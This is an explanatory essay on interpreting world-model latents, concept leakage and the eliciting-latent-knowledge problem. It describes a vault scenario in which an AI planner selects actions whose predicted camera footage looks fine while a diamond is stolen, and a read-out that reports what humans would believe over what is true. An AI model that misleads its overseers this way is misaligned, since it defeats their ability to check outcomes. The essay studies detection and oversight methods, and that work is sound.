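A latent can give a correct reading and still have no effect on the robot's plans if the transition model gets the same information from another latent. Suppose the mapping reads the cup's position from latent 12, while the transition model uses latent 90. If an engineer notices that the cup is really 10 cm further left and corrects latent 12, the display shows the right position, but the robot still plans its push for the old one because latent 90 hasn't changed.

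Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, shows that a high correlation between a latent quantity and a physical one is weak evidence that the model has learned it. Bao searched the latents of DreamerV3 models for a quantity that stays constant while a frictionless pendulum swings, and compared it with the pendulum's energy. In three models trained on video, the correlation was between 0.967 and 0.975, but in six untrained models with random weights, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.908. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, so a flexible enough read-out can recover the energy from it.

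The quantity stayed nearly constant while a model received real frames but drifted once the model predicted without them. To test whether the trained models used the quantity, Bao moved the latents back towards its original value at every step of a rollout. This reduced the error over 50 steps by 2.9% to 3.5%, while random corrections of the same kind typically increased the error by 54%. This is modest evidence that the predictions depend on the quantity, and in one of the three models some random corrections worked better than the intended one. Drift can also reveal a faulty reading without labels, since a reading of energy that changes when no energy enters or leaves must be wrong.

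The equivalent check for the robot is to change a reading and plan again. If the engineer moves the cup 10 cm left in the latent state, the planned push should start about 10 cm further left. If the plan does not change, she can look for other latents that predict the cup's position and change them together, using pairs of encoded scenes that differ only in that position.

Training can also make a model respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga does this in classifiers with an extra loss:

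L_int = average task loss with every named concept set to its true value

The unnamed latents keep the values the encoder gave them. After this training, some classifiers that had ignored corrections improved with each correction. The effect even appeared in an ordinary network when concept values overwrote 22 of its internal numbers during training, although no part of the loss trained those numbers to predict the concepts. The equivalent for a world model would be to insert true values for the cup and the knife during training and require a correct prediction of the next state.

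### Confidence, refusal and the latents without names

The sentence "The cup is on the saucer" doesn't show whether the model gives this a probability of 51% or 99%. The chance of an error also grows with the number of sentences. If ten sentences are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

One remedy is to display calibrated probabilities, so that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. For a prediction, the engineer can run 100 rollouts with different random samples and report that the cup ends up on the saucer in 70 of them. That accounts for uncertainty in the transition model but not for errors in the mapping, which need a separate calibration on labelled images. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) argues that concept predictions should come with a measure of uncertainty,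 and gives a small example in which a classifier can't recognise one of the classes without it. This is weak evidence for a world model. Calibration on one set of images also may not hold on later ones. For example, the mapping that reads the light would report the door's state with 97.5% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated on the original images but badly wrong later.

Including confidence can also bring the leak back. The difference between a probability of 0.62 and one of 0.64 may contain information about something else, as the digit scores did. The engineer could show people the full probability and give the planner only a few levels, such as "certain", "likely" and "unknown".

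Better evidence supports refusing to give a reading for unfamiliar scenes. A GlanceNet refuses an image if its latents are too far from those of every known class or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. Marconato and colleagues trained models on handwritten 4s and 5s, then tested whether the latents could be used to predict if other digits were odd or even. They scored leakage from 0% (chance accuracy) to 100% (perfect accuracy) and assigned a random answer to each refused image.

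| Model | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% |
| GlanceNet without refusal | about 30% |
| GlanceNet with refusal | about 2% |

The latents did not become any purer. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and answering only the other 15% would by itself reduce leakage from 30% to around 4.5%. This can still be the right behaviour for a robot, since "unknown" is a better reading than a confident mistake. But Marconato and colleagues set the thresholds to accept 95% of the training images, so a robot with a camera running at 20 frames per second would reject about one familiar frame a second. It would need to wait for several rejections in a row before stopping. Rejection also misses a rollout that drifts into an ordinary scene, such as one with the cup in a familiar but wrong place.

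The remaining remedy is to keep the unnamed latents. A planner that receives only the ten named variables can't react to spilled water that nobody named. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that spare capacity alone does not keep other information out of the named concepts. They built a task that depended on three independent concepts and named only two. The scores for those two absorbed information about the third, and adding a spare latent did not reliably remove it.

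Espinosa Zarlenga had more success by combining 500 unnamed latents with the L_int loss. In a bird classification task with only 22 named concepts, this model identified 73.3% of the species, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the named concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the restricted model, compared with 2.0 without L_int. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage, because the extra information stays separate from the parts that a correction changes.

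These are image classifiers, and a description that covers 22 of 522 inputs is still incomplete. The engineer could at least show how incomplete her description is by predicting all 192 latents from the ten named values and displaying the prediction error. If the error rose suddenly while every sentence in the description stayed the same, that would mean something unnamed had changed.

### When a small error changes the decision

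Suppose the cup's reading contains 5% of the knife's position, with both measured in centimetres from the middle of a one-metre table:

cup reading = c + 0.05k

A share this small would hardly affect the test protocol's scores, as in the earlier rollout example. When the knife is 30 cm to the right, the reading is off by 1.5 cm.

If the robot's task is to push the cup to the middle, the error hardly matters. A cup at 39 cm reads as 40.5 cm, but the robot still pushes it left. A cup 1 cm left of the middle reads as 0.5 cm to the right, so the robot pushes it the wrong way, but only by half a centimetre.

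Now suppose the gripper has to pass between the knife at 30 cm and the cup at 39 cm, and needs a gap of 10 cm. The true gap is 9 cm, but the cup's reading puts it at 10.5 cm, so the robot goes ahead and hits the cup or the knife. The error is the same 1.5 cm as before, but it matters more here because the true gap is only 1 cm short of the required 10 cm and a wrong decision has serious consequences.

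An error can also cancel out when the planner compares actions. If the knife stays where it is in every plan, all the predicted cup positions are wrong by the same amount, so their order is correct. The order can be wrong when plans move the knife by different amounts. Suppose the robot's task is to move the cup as far left as possible. One plan moves the cup 10 cm and leaves the knife where it is. Another moves the cup 9.5 cm and the knife 20 cm, which is read as the cup moving 10.5 cm. The planner chooses the second plan, which moves the cup less and moves the knife unnecessarily.

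The engineer can look for such cases before the robot moves. She takes the errors the mapping made on test scenes, adds them to the current readings and predictions, and plans again with each error. If the plan stays the same every time, the readings are accurate enough for this decision. If an error of a centimetre changes the plan, the robot should measure the gap again before it reaches for the knife.

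## States that the people supplying labels cannot judge

The checks so far depend on somebody knowing the right answer. The engineer can measure where the cup is and compare that with the reading. But a world model is most useful when it predicts something nobody can check in advance, and then she has to rely on a mapping fitted on easier scenes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report the information it holds internally in such cases, a problem researchers call ELK.

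### The vault and the camera

In their example, an AI system operates the doors, locks and other devices of a vault that holds a diamond. A learned model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and a planner looks for the sequence whose video they would rate highest. After some sequences, the diamond is gone but the video still looks perfect, for instance because a screen in front of the lens shows a picture of the diamond still in the vault.

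The argument that this is hard to prevent has five premises:

1. The planner considers actions too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video.
2. Some of these actions lead to a good video and a bad outcome.
3. The model's internal state differs between these outcomes and truly good ones.
4. People can reliably label only the scenes that they understand.
5. Several read-outs fit all those labels, and some of them are wrong about the scenes that people don't understand.

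Christiano and colleagues describe two such read-outs. The direct translator converts the model's state into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | No | No |
| Theft behind a screen with a visible edge | No | No |
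| Theft behind a perfect screen | No | Yes |

People can label the first three scenes correctly, and both read-outs fit those labels. The read-outs differ only on the fourth scene, which people would label incorrectly.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. If the screen is perfect and nobody ever takes it down, the missing diamond never changes a pixel, so a model trained only to predict video may not represent it, which would leave nothing to elicit. Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to facts that help the model predict, such as a theft behind a screen that later tears. The guarantees of BISCUIT and A-JEPA also don't cover a scene with a perfect picture of the diamond, because it looks the same as the real diamond. The model can infer the screen's presence only from earlier frames or from the actions that put it there.

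The fifth premise is much harder to avoid. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and a clever thief fools them in five. The direct translator's answers differ from the labels in those five cases, while the human simulator's answers match every label. Training that fits the labels as closely as possible therefore selects the human simulator, which is the wrong read-out.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one given the model's beliefs, which may be mistaken. If a model can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes in training, every model that performs optimally imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that imitates the evaluator. This second result covers any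 training strategy that does not distinguish between models that perform equally well. It does not rule out a strategy that inspects the model's internals and selects a read-out for its structure, and separate latents could help with that.

### Choosing the read-out that needs one latent

Suppose the vault's model has three separated latents: d for whether the diamond is there, s for whether a screen covers the lens, and e for whether the screen's edge is visible. The two read-outs are then

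direct translator: d

human simulator: d, or (s and not e)

Both read-outs fit the first three rows of the table, but the direct translator needs one latent and the other needs three. A penalty on the number of latents, such as the Group Lasso, therefore selects the direct translator. With mixed latents, both read-outs would draw on several latents, and the penalty would barely distinguish them. The penalty also has to be strong enough that fitting five wrong labels in 1,000 does not justify two extra latents.

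Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties, including ones on complexity and computing time, and for each found a possible model that defeats it. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe several proposals to limit how many of the model's internal numbers a read-out may use. A read-out that can choose different numbers for each scene may sometimes need fewer to determine what a person will believe than to determine what is true. Fixing the numbers in advance prevents this, but a model need not keep a given fact in a fixed place. It might hold a list of claims in some internal language, where the position of "the diamond is gone" depends on what else the model detected first.

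Component-wise identifiability would guarantee each causal variable a fixed place among the model's latents, so much of the disagreement is about which models meet its conditions. A model like BISCUIT has a fixed list of latents by design, so an engineer can test whether one of them tracks the diamond. Nobody has shown that a large model trained only to predict would arrange its knowledge this way.

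### When the belief has its own latent

Suppose guards watch the camera and run to the vault if the diamond seems to be missing. To predict what the guards will do, the model may need a latent b for what they believe. Both d and b then fit every label, and reading out either one takes a single latent, so the penalty is the same for both.

Language models give some evidence that a network can represent both what people believe and what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction marking what people of a past era believed is nearly orthogonal to the direction a truth probe uses. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

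Causal structure can sometimes show which of the latents that fit the labels is the right one. The engineer keeps every latent that fits, not only the best one, and changes each in turn. Setting d to "gone" in an ordinary scene should change what the guards believe a moment later, whereas setting b to "gone" should send them running but leave the diamond where it is. She wants the latent whose change alters the other.

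Christiano and colleagues object to a related idea, which penalises read-outs for using results that the model computes late. They imagine a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A read-out under this penalty could therefore output "safe" as soon as either fact is settled. A read-out tied to d cannot take this shortcut, but tying it to d requires a separate latent for the diamond.

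The prize results raise another difficulty for tests that change the model's state. A complicated read-out could check part of the state for signs of tampering and, when it detects them, give the answers that a person would find plausible. A function of one latent cannot do this because it takes no other part of the state as input. The Alignment Research Center agrees that intervening is much easier when each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, but doubts that this is possible in general.

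Changing d also gives a test for unfamiliar scenes. On an ordinary day, setting d to "gone" removes the diamond from the predicted video. If the diamond stays in the video when the engineer makes the same change in an unfamiliar scene, something else is producing its image, and the engineer should send somebody to look. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a more general version, which finds the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera and flags any scene where that reason doesn't explain its appearance. This version doesn't need a latent for the diamond, but it relies on a precise account of what counts as a reason, which the center was still trying to develop.

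### Latents with no human counterpart

A model can separate its variables perfectly and still have no single latent for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model with one variable for each position in space, which records what is there. For a vault measuring 5 by 5 by 3 metres, with positions 1 cm apart, the model has 75 million latents. Each holds one causal variable, but the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" depends on all of them. If the model also has a single latent for what the guards believe, a penalty on the number of latents used favours the human simulator.

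Such latents fail the test of concept alignment, and better labels of the usual kind would not fix them. Christiano and colleagues call this difficulty ontology mismatch. They think tidy mismatches like this one are unlikely, and worry more about models whose internal concepts differ from ours in ways other than being finer or coarser. Friedl and colleagues exclude the difficulty from their theorems by assuming that the model and the people use the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if nothing in the model corresponds to the question.

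The best optimistic reply is that these counterexamples are worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one possible model that defeats it, however improbable that model is. Their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it will usually fail. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

The Alignment Research Center also expects small versions of the problem to be easy. In one, a robot pushes coloured rocks and a diamond around a grid. The diamond starts on a pressure plate in view of two cameras, and after 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push it off the grid. The center sees little reason why a human simulator would be easier to learn there, so an ordinary trained classifier should distinguish a safe diamond from a decoy. This grid would also be a good first test for separated latents,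 because the experimenter knows the true state and can withhold labels for every successful decoy. Similarly, people can check nearly everything on the robot's table, so correlated labels are a more pressing danger there than a model that contains information its engineer lacks.

### Experiments beyond reliable labels

Most recent experiments use language models and test whether a read-out follows the truth or something that usually accompanies it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a hopeful result. Its method uses no human labels and searches for a consistent set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. Given pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it identified the man's post 80% of the time. This matched training on the true answers, while human judges managed 60%. But when the "right" answer was to prefer poems that mention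 the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It can bring out a distinction the experimenter cares about only if that distinction is already prominent in the model.

Truth is not always the feature that stands out most. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels and methods trained only on easy labelled examples, such as a probe fitted to statements about which number is larger. In one task, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a solution chosen at random. This is close to the vault example, because what somebody believes competes with what is true. Performance fell most when the competing feature stood out most. On political statements, most methods found the speaker's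 political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also varied how many examples of each kind the training data contained. In one test, they asked for malicious computer commands after training on data that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Data from a real vault would be equally lopsided, because robberies are rare. No method was reliable across their challenges. Combining several predictors, or combining the two families of methods, helped only partly.

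*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead tells a language model during training how good the oversight is, in the hope that the model will later behave as an ideal evaluator would want. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize entries. It objected that the model might learn how the training process produces judgments at each level of quality, and behave badly at a level that process could never have produced.

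Detecting anomalies requires less, since the detector only has to flag that something unusual is happening inside the model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors worked well on some tasks but not all. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that such techniques may be effective in low-stakes settings, but probably need to improve before anyone uses them in high-stakes ones.

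These results apply only loosely to world models. A language model learns from text full of human beliefs, so it is more likely to represent them than a model of a table is. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is more relevant to the vault because its trusted labels fit both a predictor of the combined sensor readings and a predictor of the truth. An engineer could build the same ambiguity into a simulated robot's recordings and count how often a read-out from one latent follows the truth.

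### What a safety guarantee needs from the model

Some proposals for overseeing AI depend on a world model whose states mean what people think they mean. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes systems with three components. A world model describes the effects of the AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

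The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it need not be complete, and a person need not be able to read all of it. Where the outcome is uncertain, the model should if possible include more outcomes than can really occur. For example, the gripper needs a 10 cm gap and gets a false reading of 10.5 cm. If the engineer knows that the reading is never off by more than 2 cm, the cautious model includes every gap from 8.5 to 12.5 cm, so the verifier rejects the plan.

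Only the variables in the specification therefore need names, but those names have to remain correct in situations that nobody has labelled. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the vault's system loses the diamond with a probability of at most 0.1%. If the diamond latent is wrong up to 2% of the time, and the model is otherwise right, the proof only guarantees that the real probability of loss is at most 2.1%. If nobody can bound the latent's error rate in scenes that fool people, the proof guarantees nothing about the real diamond, because the latent might only track whether the camera shows a diamond.

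People could avoid this problem by writing the model themselves. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. ARIA planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. Frontier AI would help experts build the mathematical models, and ARIA funded theorists to define formal languages for them. Variables in such a model have names from the start, so nobody has to work out which unnamed latent represents the diamond. Somebody still has to connect the named variable to the sensors, though, and a tampered camera can still make its value wrong.

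The programme has since changed direction. Its original aim in 2024, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, was to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without one. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight newer projects, worth £22 million in total, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware. These projects avoid much of the difficulty with latents because a program's code already defines the variables that a proof is about, so they are weak evidence that anyone could verify a model learned from camera data.

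*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still proposes to verify learned models. An agent would build a symbolic summary of its world model as it learns, and the verifier would check that summary. The paper cites earlier work that measures how far such a summary departs from the environment. This measurement would help with ordinary errors, but it cannot detect errors in the camera's output if it relies on that same camera.

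Sceptics can also object that a system can fail in places other than its world model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) traces failures through six stages, from observations and memory to control and later updates, and concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to establish safety. Defenders of guaranteed safety can accept this, since their definition already requires the model to cover every relevant effect. But the vault's model would then have to include the camera, the screen and the people who might tamper with either, and the engineer would need a trustworthy reading of each one the specification mentions.
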